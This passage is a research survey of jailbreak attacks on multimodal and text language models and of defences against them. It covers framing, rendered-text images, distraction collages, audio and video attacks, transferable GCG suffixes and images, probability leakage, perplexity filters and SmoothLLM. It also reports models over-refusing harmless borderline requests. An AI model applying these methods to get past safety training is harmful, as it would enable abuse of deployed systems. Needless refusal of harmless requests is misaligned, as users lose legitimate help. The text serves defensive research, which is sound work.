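A blank image adds a picture to a request without adding any meaning. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached one to each of 100 harmless requests about deception and harassment that look harmful at first sight. Refusals rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant change. On a matched set of harmful requests, the blank image also lowered the attack success rate against Claude from 18% to 0%.

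The effect was the opposite on two open models, where adding a blank image raised the attack success rate from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B and by 39 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-1.5-7B was one of the two models in which Zou, Kang and colleagues had found the shift towards harmless text, so that shift may be real in LLaVA but not typical of vision-language models.

Training seems to determine whether a blank image makes a model refuse more or less often, though the study can't show which part of training does this. Across three generations of one open model family, a blank image raised refusals of borderline questions by 8, 1 and 28 points, but only the 28-point increase was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one.

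### Harm that exists only in the combination

In some cases neither the text nor the picture is harmful by itself. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of someone with cold hands who asks for the warmest place to put them and attaches a picture of an open fire. To answer safely, the model must combine the text and the picture and infer the danger.

On a benchmark of such pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered safely 26.3% of the time and LLaVA-1.5-7B 13.2%. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 1,400 examples, half of them harmful combinations and half harmless requests about the same pictures. Their rates of safe answers rose to 69.5% and 73.7%, while refusals of harmless requests on another test rose from 0.2% to 7.0% and 6.3%. Since so few examples helped so much, a lack of such training probably explains a large part of the original failure.

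However, recognising the danger was separate from refusing. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, simple directions in the internal vectors distinguished harmful combinations from harmless ones almost perfectly, but removing these directions either left refusal intact or made the model incoherent. This resembles the finding that text models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions.

Not all of these failures are jailbreaks. The person with cold hands may be asking sincerely, and the original models may never have learned to refuse such a request. But an attacker can exploit the same weakness by splitting a harmful request between the channels.

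### Changing one factor at a time

Most multimodal attacks change several things at once, so their success rates don't show what the picture contributed. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates four factors. It combines each of its 272 harmful intents with six ways of framing the request, such as an academic analysis or a story, five kinds of picture, and two ways of delivering the instruction, as ordinary text or as words rendered in an image. This gives 16,320 inputs for each of 16 models. Comparing inputs that differ in only one factor shows the effect of that factor.

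GPT-5 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The average attack success rate ranged from 19.8% (Qwen3-VL-8B) to 72.2% (GLM-4.1V-9B) for the eight open models, and from 2.2% (GPT-5) to 78.4% (GLM-4.6V) for the models accessed through companies' services. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in the second group, had a rate of 9.0%. GPT-5's score is based on its ratings of its own answers. In a validation test, the overall success rate based on GPT-5's ratings differed by only 0.3 points from the rate based on human experts' ratings. This makes a large general bias unlikely, but GPT-5 may still have rated its own answers too leniently.

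Of the factors that leave the harmful request unchanged, framing had the largest effect. Averaged over the 16 models, attacks succeeded 64% of the time when the request was framed as a story and 23% when the prompt assigned the model a special system role. The difference was greater for some models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gave harmful answers to 91.4% of requests with academic framing and 0.7% with the system role.

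Wang and colleagues call framing the dominant source of variation overall, which is harder to establish. For 14 of the models, success ranged more widely across individual intents than across framings. But a range across 272 intents will usually be wider than one across six framings simply because it includes more values, so comparing the two doesn't show which factor matters more.

The picture had a smaller effect. A separate comparison included requests without an image and requests with images that had no relevant meaning.

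| Picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Nature scene | 35.5% |
| Random noise | 35.5% |
| Blank | 37.0% |
| Dangerous scene | 43.2% |
| Person in a professional role | 43.6% |
| Work scenario | 44.9% |
| Identity credential | 45.2% |
| Authorisation document | 47.7% |

Relevant pictures raised the success rate by 8 to 13 points, and irrelevant ones by about 2 points or less. A blank image had a small average effect, but the results in *The Uncontrolled Variable* suggest that it may have opposite effects in different models. Documents that made a request look authorised had the largest average effect, but not in every model. Gemini 3 Flash complied least often when given authorisation documents (26.8%) and most often when given work scenarios (34.6%).

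The researchers also compared how Gemma 3 12B represents an authorisation document and a dangerous scene. The internal vectors for the two kinds of picture diverged most sharply at layer 42. At that layer, with the document present, the last position before the answer attended less to both the picture and the words describing the harmful task. This fits the idea that a jailbreak draws attention away from the request. But the researchers did not alter attention to see whether refusal changed, so the lower attention could be a by-product of whatever made the model comply.

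### Words rendered as an image

The best-known attack of this kind is FigStep, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2023. It rephrases a harmful request, puts it in an image as readable text, and adds a harmless written instruction to act on it. The model reads the image and may carry out the request. According to Zou, Kang and colleagues, Gong's team explained the attack's success by showing that the internal vectors for safe and unsafe images of text were mixed together.

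The text-against-image comparison in *MMJailBench* gives a different picture. With the same wording and framing, instructions in ordinary text succeeded in 50.7% of cases and instructions in an image in 40.6%. Text also succeeded more often in all 18 categories of harm. Models can misread an image, so the researchers calculated a second rate that leaves out inputs the model did not understand:

$$\mathrm{CASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

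Here $N$ is the number of inputs and $N_{\text{mismatch}}$ is the number misunderstood. The models misunderstood 4.1% of image inputs and 0.4% of text inputs. The adjusted success rates were 42.3% for images and 50.9% for text, so misreading accounts for only a small part of the difference. The gap between images and text varied by model, from 0.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 50.5 for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

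Much of FigStep's effect probably comes from the rephrasing and the written instruction that accompanies the image. *MMJailBench* kept the wording the same, so its comparison better isolates the effect of the carrier. Its result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that models refuse harmful words in images more readily than harmful scenes.

### Pictures as distraction

An image can also contain material unrelated to the request. *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that splits a harmful request into parts, renders the parts as images and arranges them in one large image with unrelated photographs. The attack succeeded in an average of 52.4% of attempts on four closed models available in 2024. The researchers tested variations of the attack on GPT-4o to find out which elements mattered.

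| Content of the image | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Whole request | 3.2% |
| Request split into parts | 18.8% |
| Parts and random noise | 20.0% |
| Parts and copies of one related photograph | 24.7% |
| Parts and different related photographs | 32.5% |
| Parts and different unrelated photographs | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues propose that complex images weaken the model's defences by dispersing its attention. In a transformer, image positions compete with text for attention. But noise images also compete for attention, and they raised the success rate by only 1.2 points. Dispersed attention could still explain the results if photographs received higher attention scores than noise, but the researchers did not measure attention. They measured distraction as the distance between the CLIP vectors of the request and the photographs, which describes the input rather than how GPT-4o processed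 it.

Splitting the request may have worked simply because no single part stated the whole intent. The written instruction also helped by telling the model that the photographs might be useful. Without this hint, the success rate fell from 43.7% to 39.7%. In *MMJailBench*, adding a single nature scene to an unsplit request raised the success rate by less than a percentage point, so unrelated pictures seem to help an attacker mainly when combined with other changes.

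### Spoken requests

The simplest test of speech is to have software read a harmful request aloud. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests as text, rendered images, synthetic speech and video to six models, four of which accepted audio and video. When the models received a request once, with no further attack, they refused 92% to 99% of the time in nearly every combination of model and channel. Speaking the same words therefore gave an attacker little advantage.

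Persistence affected success far more than the channel did. The rewriting attack PAIR obtained full compliance on 46% to 93% of requests using text alone. The researchers also ran two other text attacks over several turns, with and without switching channels between turns. Switching did not reliably help in any of the 24 comparisons, and it reliably reduced success in six.

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) nevertheless reports that interactions between channels significantly weaken refusal in models that accept text, images and audio, and attributes this to a refusal signal that fades in the middle layers. Both findings can be true, because *MUSE* sent the complete request through one channel at a time. A model that recognises the spoken words can treat them much like text, but refusing is harder when the meaning of a request is spread over several channels.

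An attacker can also keep the words but alter the sound, for example by changing the speaker's tone, speed or accent. *MUSE* did not vary the voice, so its high refusal rates don't cover such changes. Attackers can also add optimised noise, since gradients can guide small changes to sound samples as they do for pixels. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker's task as finding a recording that produces the harmful answer while staying within a perturbation budget.

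A five-second recording with 16,000 samples per second has 80,000 values that an attacker can adjust. As with pictures, this number doesn't show how many of the changes survive the encoder. There is less evidence on audio jailbreaks than on image jailbreaks. Wen and colleagues list only eight representative jailbreak studies for audio and video together, three of which alter the signal. They name the lack of defences designed for such attacks as an open problem.

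### Requests in video

A video gives an attacker many frames in which to place a request. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (CVPR, 2026), Wang, He and colleagues first tested whether the video format itself weakens refusal. They turned six kinds of picture input into videos by repeating each picture. The table gives average attack success rates on three open models with 7 billion weights and two closed ones, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

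| Input | Single picture | Same picture repeated as a video |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request with an ordinary picture | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Generated scene | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Rendered words | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| Generated scene and rendered words | 24.0% | 22.7% |
| Optimised pixels | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| FigStep | 25.9% | 28.6% |

The paper concludes that repeated frames tend to make attacks more effective. The averages support this only for FigStep, where the gain was 2.7 points. Of the other five rates, three fell slightly and two rose by less than a point.

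Videos with varied frames did better, at 36.4%. Each frame contained the whole request, worded differently. The researchers also selected frames that resembled images of harmless text and wrote a new instruction to go with the video, so the gain over FigStep can't be attributed to varied frames alone. An earlier video attack, which required the model to solve a puzzle, averaged 13.4%, with rates from 0.3% to 23.1%.

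Wang, He and colleagues point to the models' internal vectors as an explanation. In two Qwen models, the vectors for harmful videos lay closer to those for harmless videos than the vectors for harmful pictures did to those for harmless pictures. The models were also less likely to refuse inputs whose vectors lay closer to the harmless examples. This resembles the shift measured for images. The researchers did not test whether moving the vectors would restore refusal.

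The advantage of varied frames also depended on which model judged the answers. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL was 37.1% for varied frames and 29.4% for FigStep with repeated frames. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rates were 44.0% and 42.1%.

A system prompt telling the model to examine videos carefully worked much better against repeated frames than varied ones. In one test, it cut the attack success rate from 25.0% to 0% for repeated FigStep frames, but only from 38.8% to 26.3% for varied frames.

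## Attacks without full access to the target

Companies that host chat models usually keep the weights private, so outsiders can't compute gradients for them. An attacker can instead optimise an adversarial input on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and send the result to the target. If the input works there too, it has transferred. Adversarial text has transferred between models far more readily than adversarial images, though two studies from 2026 report images that also transfer.

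### Text suffixes on hosted models

In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that GCG suffixes made on open models also worked on hosted ones. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) estimate that suffixes made on Vicuna increased harmful answers by around 24% across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. This figure is only a rough guide because it is based on a harmfulness scale that the 2023 study did not use.

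A 2024 paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. Models trained on preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, unlike models trained only to imitate sample answers. But GCG often jailbreaks Llama-2-7B-Chat, even though Meta trained it on human preferences.

In *AttnGCG*, Wang and colleagues also tested their suffixes on hosted models. The table shows success rates for ordinary GCG, as judged by GPT-4.

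| Target | Suffix made on Llama-2-7B | Suffix made on Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 40% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 82% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 preview, November 2023 | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini Pro | 15% | 5% |

The average success rate is 42.7%, but it is a poor guide to any single model because nearly all the successes come from versions of GPT-3.5. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the average falls to 31.9%. Newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were easier to attack than the June 2023 version. The paper's own method raised the average only to 45.5%. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, GCG succeeded in 0.5% of cases and AttnGCG in 1%, and both did very poorly on Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

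*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) reports high success rates for suffixes transferred from Llama 2 and Vicuna, but its only closed target was GPT-3.5. All these models are now old, so the paper doesn't show that suffixes transfer to newer hosted models.

Text built to get past one guard model can also get past another. In *Multi-Faceted Attack* (AAAI 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 to build strings that make harmful text look safe. With one set of harmful requests, the strings got past the newer Llama Guard 3 every time, but with another set only 5% of the time. Against OpenAI's moderation service, the rates were 20% with the first set and 50% with the second. Transfer can therefore depend as much on the requests as on the models.

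### What transferable suffixes have in common

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict transfer. For each of four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, they built 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

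Their main measure is the suffix push, the distance a suffix moves the model's internal vector away from refusal:

$$\Delta = a_{\text{plain}} \cdot r - a_{\text{suffix}} \cdot r$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction and the two $a$ vectors come from the end of the input, without and with the suffix. They also measured movement at right angles to $r$. If $r = (1, 0)$ and a suffix moves the vector from (10, 2) to (3, 6), the push is 7 and the sideways movement is 4.

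A larger push predicted success in all four models and was the strongest predictor in three. In Vicuna, the request itself mattered more, since requests with a strong refusal signal were harder to jailbreak. The effect of sideways movement varied between models, and similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

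Ball and colleagues studied transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. Suffixes made on Llama, which was harder to jailbreak, worked much better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama. For transfer from Llama to Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other measures at their averages. Transfer from Qwen to Llama produced too few successes to analyse.

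Wang and colleagues similarly found that suffixes from Llama-2 transferred better than those from Mixtral, which was easier to jailbreak. A suffix that overcomes strong refusal in the surrogate may be more than strong enough for a weaker target. If so, good transfer from a well-protected surrogate to a poorly protected target is little evidence that suffixes will transfer to the models attackers find hardest to jailbreak.

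Ball and colleagues also added the push to GCG's objective on Llama 3.2, testing six strengths. The best strength raised the share of request-suffix pairs that succeeded from 1.4% to 2.1%, while the two highest strengths lowered it. This supports a causal role for the push, but the improvement was small and they tested only one model.

Even changes to a single model can stop attacks from transferring between its versions. *Snare* (2026) compared base models with versions adapted through LoRA, a training method that adds small matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Suffixes made for either version almost never worked on the other. The adaptation was meant to defend against suffix searches, so ordinary retraining may have less effect.

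### Images that fail on other models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) used more than 40 open models to test whether adversarial images transfer between vision-language models, as results from image classifiers had suggested they would. They optimised each image to make harmful answers likely across many requests, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were.

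Images optimised on any one of 30 models always jailbroke that model but had little or no effect on the others, even those that shared its encoder or language model. Images optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group. This was true for all three groups of eight tested.

Jailbreak images transferred only between closely related models. In one test, four models started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data. An image made on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model it was made on. Further training on the same data also weakened transfer. An image made on a model after one pass through the data raised that model's score after three passes only from about 30% to 40%.

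Images transferred better when they were optimised on groups of models closely related to the target. Those optimised on eight very similar models came close to the maximum score on the target. However, no image transferred to one model, although it had started from the same weights as the others. Its developers had first trained the projector alone, with the language model frozen, and then trained both together. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image information enters the language model is critical.

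They also suggest that an image has too many adjustable values, far more than a short suffix, so the search can find an image that fits all eight models without finding anything that other models share. This would explain why optimising on eight models took about as many steps as optimising on one. They propose that reliable transfer might require constraints on the image, but they don't claim that it is impossible.

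### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta and colleagues offer another explanation. They distinguish attacks on the input data, which every model receives in the same form, from attacks on a model's internal representations, which differ between models. Their theory starts with a simple network

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

where $\phi$ turns the input into an internal vector of $H$ numbers and $w$ converts that vector into an output. A second network computes exactly the same outputs but arranges its internal vectors differently, with $\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $\tilde{w} = Q^{\top} w$ for some invertible matrix $Q$.

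If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, the matrix cancels out:

$$\tilde{w} \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x + \delta) = w \cdot Q Q^{-1} \phi(x + \delta) = w \cdot \phi(x + \delta)$$

The attack therefore has the same effect on both networks. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the internal vector, the second network's output is

$$\tilde{w} \cdot (\tilde{\phi}(x) + \delta) = w \cdot \phi(x) + w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

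and $Q$ no longer cancels. Suppose $w$ and $\delta$ are both (1, 0), so the attack raises the first network's output by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta$ is (0, 1) and the second network's output doesn't change. If $Q$ is a half turn, the output falls by 1, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

For a random rotation $Q$ and the most effective $\delta$ of a given length, the share of the effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. This cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$. For vectors with $H = 4{,}096$ entries, the standard deviation is about 0.016, and the chance that an attack keeps at least a tenth of its effect is less than 3 in a billion. By the paper's formulas, the typical effect falls only as $1/\sqrt{H}$ and the chance of a large effect falls exponentially with $H$, although the paper states that the size of the effect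 falls exponentially.

The theory covers networks that compute exactly the same function, which separately trained models don't. It also doesn't settle whether an image attack changes the input or the internal representations. All models receive the same pixels, so in the equations a changed image is a changed input, and the attack should transfer. Gupta and colleagues treat it as a change to internal representations because, in a typical vision-language model, the encoder and projector insert vectors into the language model that match no token. This interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on how these models behave, not on the proof.

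### Testing the explanation on real models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on new classifiers as on the ones used to find them. Changes to the vectors inside a classifier mostly failed on new classifiers. They occasionally worked at the first layer, where the classifiers may not yet have diverged much.

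For language models, they optimised 80 embeddings on one model and inserted them into others with vectors of the same width. Across eight models in three groups, the embeddings almost always failed on new targets. The strength of the attacks also varied greatly between runs, which limits what we can conclude from the failures.

They then returned to the kind of vision-language models that Schaeffer and colleagues had attacked with images. They optimised GCG suffixes on two surrogate models at a time and tested them on 14 others, with no picture in the input. Success on the new models ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher when the target had the same language model as one of the surrogates. The text attacks therefore transferred between models, although the image attacks had not. But without a picture, the text attacks did not pass through an image encoder or projector, so the comparison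 also partly reflects how closely related the language models were.

The strongest support comes from 13 versions of a single Llama model, saved at different points while the researchers trained it on three sets of data. Embeddings optimised on one version consistently worked on others, often just as well. Given the same texts, any two versions produced internal vectors with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

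This experiment also tests whether having too many adjustable values prevents transfer. The attacks on related and unrelated models both optimised 80 free embeddings, but only those on related models transferred. The number of values can't explain that difference, although it may still determine whether a search finds something that models share.

A second similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, gave a less clear result. It compares the overall arrangement of many vectors, and some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99. But it ignores rotation, so two models can score high even when one's arrangement is rotated relative to the other's. The theory predicts that attacks on internal vectors will fail in that case.

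Gupta and colleagues compared how vision-language models represent ordinary pictures. Immediately after the projector, no two models had similar vectors. When the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attack did transfer. The projectors therefore seem to stop image attacks from transferring. The successful attack requires inserting vectors into the target, so nobody could carry it out by uploading a picture.

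### An image that transfers

UltraBreak, Cui and colleagues' 2026 method, used Qwen2-VL-7B to produce a single image that also worked on models from other families. It combines their meaning-based loss with constraints that favour smooth images that still work after being moved, turned or resized. The attack also adds an instruction to each request to encourage the model to comply.

The table separates these parts, using success rates on a standard set of harmful requests. The last three columns each include the instruction and an image.

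| Model | No attack | Instruction, no image | New loss only | Constraints only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 63.3% | 57.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 51.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 17.3% | 30.0% |

The image transferred to three of the four new models. The instruction alone accounted for almost all of LLaVA-1.6's 92.9%, so that figure is not evidence of image transfer. Answer quality also varied, with average StrongREJECT scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) ranging from 0.19 on GLM to 0.79 on LLaVA.

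Cui and colleagues attribute the transfer to a smoother loss. In their plots of the loss around partly optimised images, the older token-forcing loss had many sharp local minima, while the new one had broad low regions. But without the constraints, the new loss worked well on the surrogate and poorly on most other models. The constraints alone helped transfer more than the new loss alone, although on Qwen2.5-VL neither had much effect without the other. A likely explanation is that the constraints rule out images that work only on the surrogate, and the smoother loss makes it possible to find a good image among those that remain.

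The constrained images contained shapes that resemble letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer between models because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures. If so, the image works on different models because they recognise the same shapes in it, much as they recognise the same word in a prompt.

This result fits the distinction between shared inputs and private representations, and fits Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal that constraints might be necessary even better. It doesn't confirm that aligned internal vectors explain the transfer, because Cui and colleagues didn't measure alignment. Gupta and colleagues describe alignment as one sufficient condition and allow that others may exist, so a successful transfer can't refute their account unless they specify those conditions. A better test would compare the vectors that constrained and unconstrained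 images produce in different models. If the constrained images transferred without producing more similar vectors at any layer, that would count against the account.

The results also suggest that transfer has limits. Within the Qwen family, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and worsened with a larger target. On three small hosted models, the average success rate rose from 20.0% without an attack to 32.3% with one, in a test that left out the most harmful requests. That test didn't include the instruction without the image, so it is unknown how much the image contributed.

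### One encoder and many models

Yang and colleagues report transfer between models using a different kind of search. They changed a picture until the vectors that the encoder and projector produced from it resembled those of a system prompt that tells the model to behave harmfully. They made one such picture with MiniGPT-4's encoder and tried it on five other models.

| Model | No attack | With the picture |
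|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (source of the encoder) | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0% | 67.5% |
| NVLM-D-72B | 5.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 10.0% | 17.5% |

The paper gives an average of 59.58%, which includes the model the picture was made for. For the other five models, the average rose from 14.5% to 53.5%. The paper also reports that a picture made on LLaVA-1.6 succeeded 44.3% of the time on nine unseen models, but that attack also used manipulative text, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the picture alone.

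Yang and colleagues call this a monoculture risk. If many developers use the same public encoder, or encoders that represent pictures in similar ways, one picture could affect many products. The idea is plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how similar the encoders were, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing an encoder did not help their images transfer.

The two findings may be compatible because the searches had different goals. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised for particular answers, so their images could exploit peculiarities anywhere in the surrogate. Yang and colleagues tried to make the image represent a particular meaning. If another model's encoder recognises that meaning, that model's projector can translate it, even though the two projectors produce different vectors. Transfer would then depend on alignment between the encoders, which come before the point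 where Gupta and colleagues found the models to differ.

That explanation needs better evidence, because the comparison did not include an ordinary picture. *The Uncontrolled Variable* found that a blank image raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 39 points, more than the 32.5 points that the adversarial picture added on the 13-billion-weight version. Part of the apparent transfer may therefore come from adding any picture at all. Another reason for caution is that Shayegani and colleagues failed to match pictures to text with CLIP. Matching after the projector may work better, but nobody has compared the two approaches under the same conditions.

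For now, neither study from 2026 contradicts the broad account. UltraBreak probably meets the account's condition by producing shapes that many models recognise, and the encoder attack may meet it through similar encoders. Both studies show that the earlier failures were partly due to particular search methods.

### What an interface reveals

An attacker may not need a surrogate if the target's interface also returns the probabilities of possible next tokens, as some services have done. Suppose one suffix gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 0.2%. An attacker who sees only the answers would need roughly ten thousand answers per suffix to tell the two apart reliably. With probabilities, one query per suffix may be enough.

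Probabilities let an attacker measure the loss of one candidate at a time, but unlike gradients, they don't let the attacker estimate in advance which token swaps are worth testing. In *Claudini*'s comparison, the search methods without gradients had much higher losses than GCG.

Attacks without full access can still succeed when the search begins from a good prompt. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion that starts with a handwritten template, makes random changes, and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its response the way the attacker wants. Huang and colleagues' untrained models had no resistance to an attack of this kind.

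Fine-tuning services can reveal similar information. A customer uploads example inputs with the desired answers, and the service trains a private copy of the model on them. If the service reports the loss on those examples, it reveals how likely the model was to give each answer, which is the quantity a suffix search optimizes. How useful this is depends on how precisely the service reports losses, whether it reports them for individual examples, and what it allows customers to upload.

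Rounding or hiding a model's output probabilities doesn't stop an attacker who knows which public encoder it uses, because the attacker can compute gradients through a copy of that encoder. But the attacker can't see how the private projector and language model will process the encoder's output, so an image whose encoding matches the target's exactly may still fail.

### Transferring a method instead of an input

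A search method can work on many models even if the inputs it produces don't transfer between them. The methods that *Claudini*'s agents developed on small models also worked on a much larger one, but each method ran a new search on the larger model using that model's gradients. The experiment therefore did not test whether a string made on a small model would work on the large one.

The difference matters most for models with downloadable weights. The adapted models in *Snare* resisted suffixes made on their base versions, but someone with the adapted weights can search for new ones. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would withstand a direct attack. Against a hosted model that returns only answers, a better gradient method helps only if the inputs it finds on the surrogate also work on the hosted model. A lower loss on the surrogate doesn't guarantee that,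 as UltraBreak's unconstrained images showed.

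## Defences and how they hold up

Developers have tried to counter each property that jailbreaks depend on. Some defences exploit the fact that attack text found by automated search tends to look strange or stop working when slightly altered. Others train the language model or its image encoder to withstand attacks, and others use separate software to check the model's inputs and outputs. Many of these defences stop nearly every attack their designers tried but fail against attackers who adapt to them.

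### Filters for improbable text

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a simple defence is to measure how predictable a prompt is. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a prompt with $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Filtering takes little computation, but a strict threshold may also reject legitimate text that looks unusual, such as computer code.

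*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate to near zero. The filter was much less effective against PAIR, whose prompts are readable prose, reducing its success by only 32% across four models.

A filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt can also miss a suffix surrounded by ordinary text. Suppose the 20 tokens of a suffix each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000. If an attacker adds 1,980 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 21. Checking short stretches separately would expose the suffix, but more checks mean more false alarms.

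### Random changes to the prompt

Small changes usually break adversarial suffixes, because the search that produces them optimises one exact string. When Robey and colleagues randomly replaced 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes, the attack success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2 to under 1% on both.

SmoothLLM uses this fragility as a defence. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A judge decides which answers are jailbroken, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that agrees with the majority. With more than six copies, GCG's success rate was below 1% on both models.

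If each of nine copies is jailbroken independently with probability $p$, the vote fails when at least five are:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

For $p = 0.2$, the failure rate is about 2%. If an adaptive attacker finds a prompt that survives the changes and raises $p$ to 0.7, the failure rate is about 90%. Adding copies helps only while $p$ is below one half. With 21 copies, the failure rate falls to 0.1% for $p = 0.2$ and rises to 97% for $p = 0.7$.

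Robey and colleagues proved a similar result for suffixes that stop working once $k$ or more characters change. Their average Llama-2 prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt therefore alters about nine characters of the suffix, which is enough if $k$ is 5 but usually not if $k$ is 12. But the attacker chooses the suffix and so has some control over $k$.

PAIR writes its prompts in prose, which can survive a few typing errors. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it reduced the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested an adaptive version of GCG, which optimised suffixes on a smooth approximation of the defence because the vote has no usable gradient. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes, which could mean the defence is robust or the approximation was poor.

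The defence runs the model once per copy and makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant avoids most of this loss by answering the unaltered prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. The paper reports that the variant gives similar protection, which is puzzling because if the changes disable an attack in the copies, the vote finds no jailbreak and the variant answers the original prompt with the attack intact.

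### Defences that only hide the gradient

A gradient search for an adversarial input can fail because none exists or because the gradient doesn't lead to one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called the second case obfuscated gradients. A defence that relies on obfuscated gradients makes the usual search fail but leaves the model nearly as vulnerable as before.

Suppose software rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model receives an image. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96, so the gradient is zero and gives projected gradient descent no direction in which to change the pixel. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient at 96 as if there were no rounding, learn that a higher value would help the attack, and change the pixel from 100 to 105, which rounds to 112. A change of 5 levels then alters the model's input by 16. Bhagwatkar and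 colleagues used the same idea against image tokenizers, and Rando and colleagues trained a smooth stand-in.

A defence may be hiding the gradient if an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does. Another sign is that a search for an adversarial image fails even with no limit on how much it can change the original. The search could replace the entire picture, so its failure probably reflects a problem with the search.

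In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. A designer's own test, like the one for SmoothLLM, is therefore limited evidence of robustness.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training tries to make the model itself robust. In its strongest form, each training step first searches for the most damaging change to an input and then adjusts the model to withstand it:

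$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x + \delta)\right]$$

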